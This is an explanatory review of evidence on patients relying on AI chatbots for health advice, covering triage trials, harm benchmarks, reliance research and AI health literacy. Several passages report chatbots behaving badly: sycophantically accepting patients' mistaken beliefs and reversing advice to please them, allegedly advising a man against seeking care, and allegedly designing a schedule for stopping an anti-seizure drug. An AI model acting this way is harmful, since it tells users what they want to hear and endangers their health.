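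In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Participants had every detail in front of them but did not know which ones mattered, and a doctor would have asked questions to get them. The models named a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full text of the case.

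More correct answers were lost after the model had mentioned the right condition. A typical conversation produced two or more possible explanations, only about a third of them correct, and participants had to choose among them. Out of 100 conversations, the model could have named a relevant condition in roughly 95 and did so in about 70, but participants wrote one down in 34 at most. About 25 correct answers were lost while people described the problem and the model interpreted it, and about 36 more between the model's reply and the participant's decision. The second loss may be larger, since some participants probably recognised the condition without help.

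The models made errors of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A patient who sees only one reply cannot know that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice.

The gap is smaller for triage because the models were not good at it themselves. Even with the full scenario, they chose the right course of action only a little more than half the time, so a participant who followed their advice perfectly would still often have gone to the wrong place.

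Participants were imagining someone else's illness, so real patients might do better or worse than they did. A person in pain can check whether it gets worse when they breathe in, and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully. But they may also be frightened, or hoping to hear that it is nothing serious.

### Whether newer models close the gap

The three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. There appears to be no published repeat of the trial with current models, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

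Newer models may be better at recovering details that patients leave out at the start of a conversation, for example by asking whether a headache came on suddenly. OpenAI had physicians write answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free ChatGPT users receive, above those the first group wrote. OpenAI also reports that this model failed to ask for needed context less often than older models or the physicians who wrote answers.

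This was the company's own test, and it scored written answers without measuring what patients did after reading them. Bean and colleagues had also tried replacing their participants with patients simulated by a language model, and found that the simulations did not predict how real people would fare. Better scores on realistic conversations are encouraging, but they do not replace a trial with the public.

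There is recent evidence that even doctors leave good chatbot suggestions unused. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) describes a randomised study, run in 2026, in which 101 US physicians wrote management plans for patients with problems outside their specialty. Each doctor worked on some cases with ordinary reference sources, some with GPT-5.4, and some with any tool they liked. Access to AI modestly improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of the leading models working alone, and many left out appropriate recommendations that the chatbot had given.

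The doctors who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case. They would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the chatbot, if they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans. A patient is less likely than a doctor to notice which of eight suggestions matters most. But these doctors were writing plans for strangers in a study, and a patient worried about a lump may read every line.

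### How ChatGPT Health sorted emergencies

The Oxford trial used general-purpose models without a health label. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, also published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, tested the labelled product, then called ChatGPT Health. The study was run by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and involved no patients. Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes, or short case descriptions, from 21 areas of medicine, and three physicians used published guidelines to agree on the correct urgency of each.

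The researchers then wrote 16 versions of every vignette by varying four features with two options each: the patient's race, the patient's gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether other people played down the symptoms. This gave 960 responses, but they come from only 60 vignettes, so one badly handled vignette can count 16 times.

ChatGPT Health was most accurate on cases of intermediate urgency and least accurate on emergencies and non-urgent cases. It recommended less urgent care than people needed in 52% of emergencies and sorted the other 48% correctly. It sorted only 35% of non-urgent cases correctly. Cases at the lowest level can only be misjudged as too urgent, so about 65% of them must have received advice that was too urgent. Some summaries, including Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), mistakenly present 35% and 48% as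 error rates, which makes the performance on non-urgent cases look much better than it was.

ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its failures included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and the early stages of respiratory failure. Digital Health Insights describes a response in which ChatGPT Health explained the danger of a patient's breathing problem and then advised waiting. A patient would have had to notice that the advice contradicted the explanation.

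When someone in the vignette played the symptoms down, the odds of a less urgent recommendation rose by a factor of 11.7 in borderline cases. That increase would turn a hypothetical 10% chance of advice that was too relaxed (odds of 1 to 9) into about 57% (odds of 1.3 to 1). People often include a relative's opinion when they describe their symptoms. Race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effect, although 60 vignettes are too few to rule out small differences.

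ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a message directing people at risk of suicide to crisis help. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports that, in vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the message appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when the person had named a specific method, which clinicians regard as a sign of greater danger. A family that has seen the message once might reasonably but wrongly assume it will always appear.

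### The dispute over the test

Critics object that nobody uses a chatbot the way the Mount Sinai researchers did. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) lists the instructions given with each vignette. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message, ask no clarifying questions and state its confidence as a number. A model that would have written "go to hospital now if your breathing gets any worse" had to answer with a single letter instead.

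The same paper reports an experiment on models whose inner workings can be inspected. Internal signals linked to medical content were active while these models read the case, whether they then had to write freely or pick a letter, but were inactive when the models picked the letter. This is a plausible reason why a forced choice could go wrong when a written answer would not. The critics also ran two replications of the triage test, one of which compared five leading models under the original rules and with messages written as patients might write them. As their title indicates, they hold the format partly responsible but do not clear the models of blame.

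Digital Health Insights reports that OpenAI made a similar objection, saying that people are meant to use the product in conversations of several turns. This is a fair description of the product, but many people will ask once and act on the first reply. The Oxford participants also left out details even when they could have gone on talking.

The vignettes may also have made ChatGPT Health look better than it was. As the critics themselves point out, whoever writes a complete case has already done much of the triage by deciding which details to include. A real patient with ketoacidosis may mention only thirst and a stomach ache. The format probably made the chatbot look worse, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

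The researchers acknowledge that their result reflects one point in time. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) notes that the models change often and that the team plans to test later versions. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, does not want the tools withdrawn and told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real" because many people have limited access to care.

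OpenAI has since claimed a large improvement. According to Fierce Healthcare, OpenAI's vice-president for health products, Ashley Alexander, said at the July launch that the latest GPT-5 models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time. These figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations.

An outside benchmark supports the first claim more than the second. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, from the health technology company Cortico, tests 20 models on 900 cases to see whether they send the serious ones for urgent attention. The six best models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, missed 1.9% to 2.5% of the serious cases and escalated 27% to 29% of the harmless ones. The older GPT-5.2 missed about as few but escalated 40% of the harmless cases, so the newer models have improved mostly by raising fewer false alarms. The cases and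 scoring differ from OpenAI's, and the difference in results may come partly from where each test draws the line between harmless and serious.

False alarms matter because serious illness is rare among people who ask. Suppose 1,000 people describe symptoms and 50 are seriously ill. A chatbot that misses 2% of serious cases will miss one person. If it also escalates 28% of the other 950, it will send 266 people for urgent care they do not need, and only 49 of the 315 people it sends, about one in six, will be seriously ill. At the 1% false alarm rate that OpenAI claims for its own models, it would send about ten people unnecessarily. People who have had one or two false alarms may ignore the next warning, even if it is correct.

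### Harmful advice in answers to doctors' questions

Medical advice involves more than judging urgency. NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, measures how often a model's recommendations could hurt someone if a clinician simply followed them. Its 100 core cases come from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists about their patients. A doctor had already examined each patient, chosen the relevant facts and put the question in medical language, so the benchmark does not show how models handle patients' own questions.

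For each case, three physicians rated dozens of possible actions on a scale from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). A model makes a severe error if it recommends or omits an action and all three physicians consider that choice severely harmful. Across 20 recent models and four specialised clinical tools, the share of cases with a potential severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The specialised tools, which search medical literature and guidelines before they answer, had the lowest rates.

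More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested giving the drug again, more slowly and with protective medicines. A specialist can notice a wrong recommendation like Gemini's, but an omission is harder to notice because everything in the response may be correct.

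Wu and colleagues also scored doing nothing, which carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, and every model did better. That comparison is relevant to a patient who cannot see a specialist for months, but only if the patient would otherwise get no advice. The rates also depend on a strict marking scheme, which often counted an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it. Wu and colleagues caution that they are not rates of harm to real patients.

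Performance also fell when the researchers changed details that should not have mattered, such as an unrelated item in the medical history. Patients regularly include such details, often without knowing they are irrelevant.

There is less evidence on patients' own questions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions unsafe, and notes that such questions are rare in the standard benchmarks. These percentages are not comparable with the severe-error rates, which are the share of cases with at least one severe error when judged against a long list of actions.

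Models also do worse when they have little information. In a 2026 study reported by Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, researchers gave 21 general-purpose models 29 published cases in stages, starting with age, gender and symptoms and later adding physical examination findings and laboratory results. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis, but every model failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor considers before the tests come back.

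A person at home is usually at that first stage. A chatbot that identifies a rare disease from a full hospital work-up may still be a poor guide on the first evening of a stomach ache, when the useful answer is a list of possible causes and what would rule out the dangerous ones.

### What chatbots do well

Chatbots are most useful when the patient already has the relevant information and needs help understanding it. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, written for American family doctors, Lin criticises symptom advice but accepts several low-stakes uses: translating medical jargon, suggesting possible causes to consider, summarising research or test results, and preparing questions for an appointment.

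When a patient receives a scan report with the words "mild degenerative changes, no acute abnormality", a chatbot given the whole text can explain that the scan shows ordinary wear and no new injury. The patient can compare each part of the explanation with the report and ask the doctor about it later. The Oxford problem mostly does not arise, because the patient does not have to work out which symptoms matter. The task also suits language models because they are trained on many plain explanations of the same phrases. Casino and colleagues found that models can also match a requested reading level closely.

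OpenAI's tests give this limited support. The physicians who preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were judging qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication, which all matter when someone wants a result explained. OpenAI also monitors real conversations for possible factual errors. In June it reported that the share of health responses with at least one flagged error had fallen by 71% in two months, but it did not publish the rate itself, so it is hard to judge how many errors remain.

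No independent trial has tested chatbots on these everyday tasks. Researchers could give patients their own test results with or without a chatbot, then check a week later what they understood and whether they had made the right appointment. Without such trials, the case for these uses rests on the reasoning above, companies' own evaluations and patients' accounts. One early tester told OpenAI that ChatGPT had turned scattered records of several overlapping problems into a clear timeline and summaries for a physical therapist. That is useful, but companies choose which testimonials to publish.

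Using a chatbot to prepare for an appointment has a further advantage, because a clinician sees the patient soon afterwards and can correct mistakes. If the chatbot suggests six questions and one is silly, the doctor can say so in a few seconds. *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026) reports that Jordan Dale, who is responsible for health AI at Houston Methodist Hospital, wants patients to use the tool as long as they show him the chat. The chat also lets the doctor see what the patient left out, and Dale names missing context as a main reason why answers miss the mark.

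A patient can mistake a chatbot's general explanation for a judgement about their own case. Suppose a blood test shows slightly low haemoglobin, and the chatbot explains that mild anaemia is common and often caused by too little iron. This is true, and it may fully explain the result in a young woman with heavy periods. In a man of 70, the same result can be an early sign of bleeding from bowel cancer, and he needs further tests. If he typed only the number, or if the reply doesn't mention bleeding until its fifth paragraph, he may buy iron tablets and think he has dealt with the problem.

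## When reliance on AI advice is misplaced

Reliance on AI advice is misplaced when a patient follows wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejects right advice (under-reliance). A 70-year-old man with anaemia over-relies on a chatbot if he buys iron tablets because it called his condition common, when he should be tested for bleeding. He under-relies on it if it tells him to get tested and he dismisses this as a routine chatbot warning.

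### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a tool's advice in a particular case, while trust is an attitude, the degree to which a person believes the tool is competent and honest. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also treats over-reliance as a behaviour, whatever the person feels about the tool, and counts handing a tool a decision that it should not make at all.

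Trust makes people more likely to rely on a chatbot, but other factors also affect reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on a tool to save time or effort. At two in the morning, someone may follow the advice of a chatbot they don't think much of because nobody else is awake. People may also ignore a chatbot they think highly of when it advises seeing a specialist, because the visit costs too much.

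Surveys can measure only patients' attitudes toward chatbot advice, not whether they follow it when it is wrong. *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management* (Alzghaibi, 2026) surveyed 475 people with diabetes or high blood pressure, recruited mostly through WhatsApp support groups in Saudi Arabia. About 45% agreed that they trusted a chatbot's medical information, while 67% were comfortable relying on it alongside professional care. The second figure is probably higher because a doctor's involvement makes people feel safer using a tool they doubt.

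To measure misplaced reliance, a researcher has to know which advice is right, show people both right and wrong advice, and record what they decide. If an experiment shows only wrong advice, a lesson that makes people reject everything will look completely successful. The best designs ask for a decision before and after the advice, because a person who would have made the same choice anyway has not relied on the tool. The over-reliance rate is then the share of wrong advice that people follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject.

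### How a warning can lower trust and make decisions worse

In an invented example, a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The user follows 72 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. In the other 12 cases, the user decides alone and gets half of them right. That makes 72 + 6 = 78 good decisions.

The user then reads a blanket warning that AI makes mistakes, and follows a quarter fewer correct answers and a quarter fewer wrong ones. Another user with the same habits takes a lesson on choosing which answers to follow, and the answers they stop following are mostly wrong.

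| Invented figures | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Good decisions made alone | All good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 72 | 16 | 6 of 12 | 78 |
| After a blanket warning | 54 | 12 | 17 of 34 | 71 |
| After a lesson in selectivity | 70 | 8 | 11 of 22 | 81 |
| Following every answer | 80 | 20 | none to make | 80 |

The warning cuts the over-reliance rate from 80% to 60%, and a questionnaire would probably show lower trust as well. But the warning also raises the under-reliance rate from 10% to about 33%, and the user makes seven fewer good decisions. The lesson lowers over-reliance further, to 40%, and raises under-reliance only slightly.

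Suppose a user stops following r right answers and w wrong ones, and has a probability p of deciding well alone. The number of good decisions changes by

p × w − (1 − p) × r.

When users drop a wrong answer, they gain a good decision with probability p, the chance that they decide well without it. When they drop a right answer, they lose a good decision with probability 1 − p. If p is 0.5, the warning, which leads users to drop 4 wrong answers and 18 right ones, changes the expected number of good decisions by 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 18 = −7. The lesson, which leads them to drop 8 wrong answers and 2 right ones, changes it by 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = +3.

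The result depends on what people do when they don't follow the chatbot. If the user phones a pharmacist who is right nine times out of ten, p is 0.9 and the same blanket warning adds about two good decisions. So a warning can help people who have someone better to ask and harm people who would guess instead. The table also shows that the selective user makes only one more good decision than someone who follows everything. When a tool is right far more often than its user, being selective helps only if the user is good at spotting the wrong answers. A user who judged every answer correctly would make 90 good decisions.

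### Why counting good decisions is not enough

Counting bad decisions gives them all equal weight, but a missed heart attack is far worse than a needless trip to the doctor. Suppose a needless visit has a harm score of 1 and a missed emergency has a score of 50 (these scores are also invented). If the user's 22 bad decisions before the lesson were all needless visits, the total harm is 22. If the 19 bad decisions after the lesson include 18 needless visits and one missed emergency, the total is 18 + 50 = 68. The user makes fewer bad decisions after the lesson but ends up much worse off.

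With these weights, going to hospital is the better choice whenever the chance of a serious illness is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. In the earlier calculation for a cautious chatbot, only about one in six of the people it sent for urgent care was seriously ill, but all of them would have been right to go. Advice to stay at home needs to be much more dependable, because it is worth following only when the chance of serious illness is below 2%. Needless visits lead to bills, crowded emergency departments and tests that carry their own risks, so a patient who pays out of pocket may reasonably set the threshold higher. Researchers should at least report needless visits and missed serious illnesses separately, since an average can hide a rise in missed illnesses.

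### Whether lay people can tell good advice from bad

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), an MIT Media Lab study published in *NEJM AI*, asked 300 people without medical expertise to judge answers to health questions. Doctors on an online health platform wrote some of the answers, and a language model wrote the others, which physicians sorted into high and low accuracy.

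Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the AI's. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'. They said they would be likely to act on the inaccurate answers, some of which were potentially harmful or would have led them to seek unnecessary care.

Raters may have noticed some difference in quality, because the accurate AI answers did better against the doctors' than the inaccurate ones did. But a reader at home sees only one answer and has no reason to suspect an inaccurate one that seems as good as a doctor's. Completeness may explain part of the result, since models usually write longer answers than doctors do online. The model tested is now several generations old, and newer ones give fewer inaccurate answers. The study also measured people's ratings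 and intentions rather than what they did with the advice.

In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 participants each read eight short descriptions of symptoms, picked one of three diagnoses and said how confident they were. They then heard a recommendation they believed came from an AI, and chose again. The researchers had scripted the recommendations to agree or disagree with the participant's first choice. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI disagreed with them and in 1.2% when it agreed.

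The script did not depend on which diagnosis fitted best, so participants who had started with the best one heard the same confident disagreement as everyone else. Switching can still be reasonable, because a lay person choosing among three diagnoses is often close to guessing. In the invented example above, following all the advice was nearly the best policy. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so their figures show reliance but not how much of it was misplaced. Most participants were friends or contacts of the researchers, and the patients were imaginary.

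Participants grew more confident when the AI agreed with them, while disagreement barely changed their confidence. If the person and the AI are both wrong, the AI's agreement falsely confirms the mistake and makes the person surer of it. This risk is harder to see because it doesn't show up in a count of changed answers. Someone who has become certain that a lump is harmless may wait longer before showing it to a doctor.

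### Why medical advice is hard for a patient to check

People get slower and less reliable feedback on health advice than on directions or recipes. Most colds, rashes and sore backs get better whatever the patient does, so bad advice often seems to have worked. A poor decision about blood pressure may have no visible effect for ten years.

Patients mostly lack the knowledge to check a chatbot's reasoning. In *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, Du, Paluch and colleagues (2024) watched a patient with long-standing neck pain consult GPT-4 while a doctor looked on. GPT-4 repeatedly wrote that it was not a doctor, then suggested ibuprofen, among other things. The patient thought that sounded right, but accepted the doctor's objection that constant use would make ibuprofen less effective and push up the dose.

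The doctor's reason is doubtful. Loss of effect is a familiar problem with opioids, whereas the main worries about long-term ibuprofen are stomach bleeding and damage to the kidneys and heart. Du and colleagues caution that the conversation does not establish the correct treatment. The patient could not check either explanation, so the choice was between their sources. That is reasonable, because a doctor can examine a neck and has a licence to lose. Patients judge most medical advice by its source, but they have few of the usual clues for judging a chatbot. This was a single patient and a single doctor, but the doctor said that checking GPT-4's replies was more work than making the diagnosis without it, which suggests that patients can be expected to do little checking.

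Asking the chatbot again is a weak check, because models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, a tendency called sycophancy. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) rewrote medical test cases as patients' descriptions of their own illness and added mistaken beliefs, some stranger than others. The models accepted even a made-up condition, and they changed their diagnosis when the patient blamed an unrelated organ. The cases contained more clinical detail than a lay person would give, so the results may differ in everyday conversations. But Du's patient also reported that GPT-4 would reverse its advice when users seemed to want a different answer.

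Using a chatbot to check other sources has a similar weakness. In Alzghaibi's survey, 55% said they used one to verify health information they had seen online. This may well catch crude misinformation on social media, where even an imperfect model is more accurate than the average post, but it offers less protection when the question contains the patient's theory.

### Cases of harm

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (*Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 2025) describes the bromide poisoning of a 60-year-old man, who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had decided to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had spent three months using sodium bromide, bought online, instead of table salt. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis, and his blood level was more than 200 times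 the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

The doctors who treated a man for bromism after he sought diet advice from ChatGPT never saw the conversation. He told them he had read that bromide can replace chloride, and they thought the answer had probably concerned other purposes, such as cleaning. If so, it may have been chemically correct but dangerous as dietary advice. When the doctors put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, its reply also included bromide. It mentioned that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the case, pointed to the company's terms, which say the service is not for diagnosing or treating any condition.

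Two lawsuits against OpenAI allege harm that built up over longer periods, though no court has yet tested either. Scott Winters, the Florida man with the pulmonary embolism, sued in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. According to ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), he says that GPT-4o told him in 2025 to stay at home and limit his movement when he had dizzy spells. He says it later described tenderness in his groin as probably not dangerous, and he was in hospital the next day. He also alleges in his complaint that ChatGPT at first advised him to consult a professional but eventually stopped. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Its spokesperson said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, and that blaming chatbots alone for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem.

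The parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT helped her cut her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams to zero before she died. They allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule for reducing the dose and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The cause of death was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who take their medicine, so the court will have to consider whether the reduction contributed, as well as what ChatGPT wrote. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that she sent ChatGPT more than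 1,500 messages a week in 2025.

Experiments that score one answer at a time would miss much of this. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance on a particular answer from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the tool replace one's own judgement. If the complaints are accurate, each reply in these conversations made the next one easier to accept, and a person who might have questioned an instruction to stop a drug outright instead agreed to a series of small reductions.

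### Cases where the advice helped

Harm from over-reliance shows up in hospital records and lawsuits. People who ignore a correct suggestion usually never learn that it was correct, and nobody writes a case report about it. Published cases therefore make over-reliance look like the only danger, and they cannot show how common either error is among the hundreds of millions of people who ask chatbots about their health.

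In 2023 the American television programme *Today* reported on a boy called Alex, who had seen 17 doctors in three years for chronic pain. His mother typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis and Alex had an operation. Success stories are reported selectively, as lawsuits are, and a chatbot that suggests rare diseases will usually be wrong. But if his mother had dismissed the suggestion because it came from an AI, Alex might have waited much longer for a diagnosis.

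In controlled studies, people also left good suggestions from chatbots unused. This was true of participants in the Oxford trial and of the doctors Wu and colleagues tested, although the doctors had years of training to help them judge the suggestions.

Patients can also use a chatbot's advice without following it. An internal medicine resident writing for Johns Hopkins Medicine describes a patient to whom a chatbot had given a dramatic recommendation about a mildly abnormal test result. Following it would have been over-reliance. Instead, the patient took it to the doctor, who could explain what the number meant. The chatbot was wrong about the result, but without it the patient might never have looked at the result or asked about it.

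## What a patient needs to be able to tell

AI health literacy is the knowledge and skill needed to choose, question and check AI tools for health purposes. A patient who takes a chatbot's recommendation to a doctor before acting on it is showing some of this literacy. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) emphasises understanding what an AI system produces and acting on it safely. *AI Health Literacy* (Scherenberg, 2026) also covers judging whether a task suits AI and knowing when to turn to a professional.

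### How it differs from other kinds of literacy

| | What it covers | How researchers usually measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Health literacy | Finding, understanding and using health information | Short tests of reading and numbers, such as the Newest Vital Sign |
| Digital health literacy | Doing the same with electronic sources | eHEALS, eight statements on which people rate themselves |
| General AI literacy | Recognising AI, knowing roughly how it works, using it and judging its output | Mostly self-rating scales |
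| AI health literacy | Choosing, questioning and checking AI tools for health purposes | No validated test for patients |

A patient can have health literacy and digital health literacy but lack AI health literacy. For example, a retired nurse knows that a fever during chemotherapy is an emergency. She looks up her results in her clinic's patient portal, the secure site for records and messages, and can tell a good health website from a bad one. But when the portal's new assistant answers her question about a potassium result within three seconds, she assumes that her doctor approved the reply, because for years every message there came from clinic staff. Her grandson, a programmer, would not make that mistake, but he might not know which facts about his own illness to give the assistant.

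Scherenberg says that AI health literacy builds on older kinds of literacy without replacing them. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou arranges them in layers, with basic health literacy at the bottom, but cautions that nobody has shown that people need the lower layers first. She found no validated test of AI health literacy in a search that ended in April 2025. Researchers have since published *The Scale for AI Literacy in Health Care Workers*, but there still seems to be nothing comparable for patients.

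### Why self-ratings mislead

eHEALS, the eHealth Literacy Scale, dates from 2006 and asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I know which health information can be found on the internet". Beets and colleagues used it in their Dutch survey, together with 18 AI tasks on which people rated their own ability from 0 to 10. The answers to the AI items agreed with one another almost perfectly (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.97, where 1 is the maximum). Such a figure shows that people answer the items alike, not that they can do the tasks. Someone who gives themselves 8 for everything is very consistent, whether or not they deserve it.

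The 2011 Dutch validation study *Does the eHealth Literacy Scale (eHEALS) Measure What it Intends to Measure?* also concluded that the scale was highly consistent but not a valid measure of eHealth literacy. Scores had no significant link with age or education, the best predictors of ordinary health literacy.

*Perceived and Performed eHealth Literacy* (Neter and Brainin, 2017) compared people's ratings of their own skills with their performance. The researchers visited 82 Israelis aged 50 and over at home and gave each of them 15 health tasks on a laptop. The success rate was 83% for finding information, 63% for judging it and 57% for applying it. The correlation between self-rating and performance was 0.34, so self-ratings accounted for about 12% of the differences in performance. For judging information, the skill that matters most with a chatbot, the correlation was only 0.24, and self-ratings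 accounted for about 6% of the differences.

Self-ratings carry some information, since the better performers rated themselves higher on average. The participants also had to use an unfamiliar computer, and the tasks involved websites, not chatbots. But people's ratings of their own AI skills also seem unreliable. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' self-ratings predicted neither how they used a language model nor how well they did on a science task. A workshop improved how they used the model but barely changed their self-ratings, so a self-rating questionnaire alone would have missed most of the benefit.

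Knowing more about AI may make people worse at judging their own work. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports an experiment in which people who used AI scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by four points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately.

Most researchers still use self-rating questionnaires. *Performance-Based Measurement of eHealth Literacy* found that only 33 of 313 studies tested what people could do. *AI and algorithmic literacy among health workers* found that research on staff also favored self-rating. Time is an obvious reason, as Neter and Brainin's tasks took about an hour and a half per person. A shorter test for patients might show them a reply from a portal assistant and one from a public chatbot, ask them who had read each one, and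 then see what they did with one right answer and one wrong one.

### Six questions about any tool

A warm tone can even mislead patients. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes that replies which raters found more empathic were sometimes further from the scientific consensus and more likely to cause harm. It is more useful to ask how the service works:

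1. Does a clinician see this, and when? A doctor who reads an answer before it arrives can stop a mistake. A doctor who reads a sample of answers next month can only help later patients.
2. Who is responsible? If a clinic's agent gives bad advice, the patient can complain to someone who owes them a duty of care. With a public chatbot, the patient mostly has the company's terms of use.
3. What does it know about me? A chatbot gives general advice if it lacks the one fact that makes a person's case unusual. Even connected medical records can be out of date.
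4. What may it do? Explaining what a result usually means is informing, telling this patient to repeat the test is advising, and issuing a treatment is prescribing. Mistakes cost more as a tool moves from informing to prescribing. A chatbot can also slip from informing to advising within one reply, so it helps to notice when "people often" turns into "you should".
5. What happens in an emergency? Some clinics have software that alerts a nurse to a worrying symptom. A public chatbot can usually only tell the patient to call for help. It is best to find this out before feeling ill.
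6. Where does my information go? The answer determines who can read or reuse a sensitive question. It also determines whether the patient's own doctor will learn of it. Someone who wrongly thinks the doctor reads the chat may not mention the symptom again.

In the focus groups described in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, participants wanted a clear distinction between messages from AI and notes from a clinician. One wanted to know at the outset whether a message was "summarizing or interpreting" the results.

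Scherenberg's own framework is more about how a person uses a tool than about the tool itself. She suggests that patients consider what they are using it for, in what circumstances, and whether they can check the answer. The circumstances include the patient's state, which the six questions leave out. Someone who is frightened or in pain may describe symptoms badly and take a tentative answer as permission to wait. The format also matters, because people can reread a written answer and compare it with a source, but have to remember a spoken one.

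### Preparing for care and replacing it

*Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* (Sidiropoulou, da Ponte and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between using a chatbot to prepare for care and using it as a substitute. A chatbot helps a patient prepare when it explains terms, helps her word her questions or organizes her symptoms for the clinical team. It replaces care when it settles something she should decide with a clinician, such as which operation to have or whether a symptom can wait. The paper illustrates the distinction with invented cases based on clinical experience and offers it as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

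In one case, a woman in her sixties has a temperature of 38.1 °C ten days after her first chemotherapy. She does not want to spend the night in an emergency department, so she asks a chatbot. It does not ask about her treatment, and tells her to drink fluids, rest, take something for the fever and see a doctor if she gets worse. Eighteen hours later she arrives at hospital with low blood pressure and bacteria in her blood. Chemotherapy had destroyed most of the white cells that fight infection, so her fever was an emergency, although the same advice would have been fine for most people with a fever.

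Another woman on chemotherapy becomes breathless on the stairs. The chatbot asks when this began, whether it happens at rest, and what her temperature and oxygen level are. It then directs her to the cancer service's urgent phone line without suggesting a cause. She phones within the hour, and the service assesses her that night.

Whether a chatbot's reply prepares or misleads a patient can depend on how she uses it. In one written case, a woman sees redness spreading from her drain and has a slight fever five days after a mastectomy with an implant. A chatbot describes normal healing, lists warning signs and suggests a review if the problem persists. She waits, and two days later she is back in the operating theatre with an infected implant. If she had read the list to a nurse over the phone that first evening, the same reply would have prepared her well.

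Cautious advice can replace care too. A woman on an immunotherapy drug develops diarrhoea, and a chatbot tells her to have no more treatment until it settles. Her doctors may also pause the drug, but they have to rule out infection and may need to give steroids. She stops the drug without contacting them, so she gets neither the tests nor any steroids she needs. Another woman, who has finished cancer treatment, asks a chatbot several times a day whether a pain means the cancer is back. Each reply could be harmless on its own, but together they replace the help she needs with her anxiety.

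Patients may not notice when they start relying on a chatbot for clinical judgment. In open comments in Alzghaibi's survey, 23 people wrote that chatbots should never replace a professional diagnosis, while 19 wrote that a chatbot had helped them decide whether to seek treatment and how urgent their condition was. Those 19 were using it for triage, which is a large part of what nurses do on telephone advice lines.

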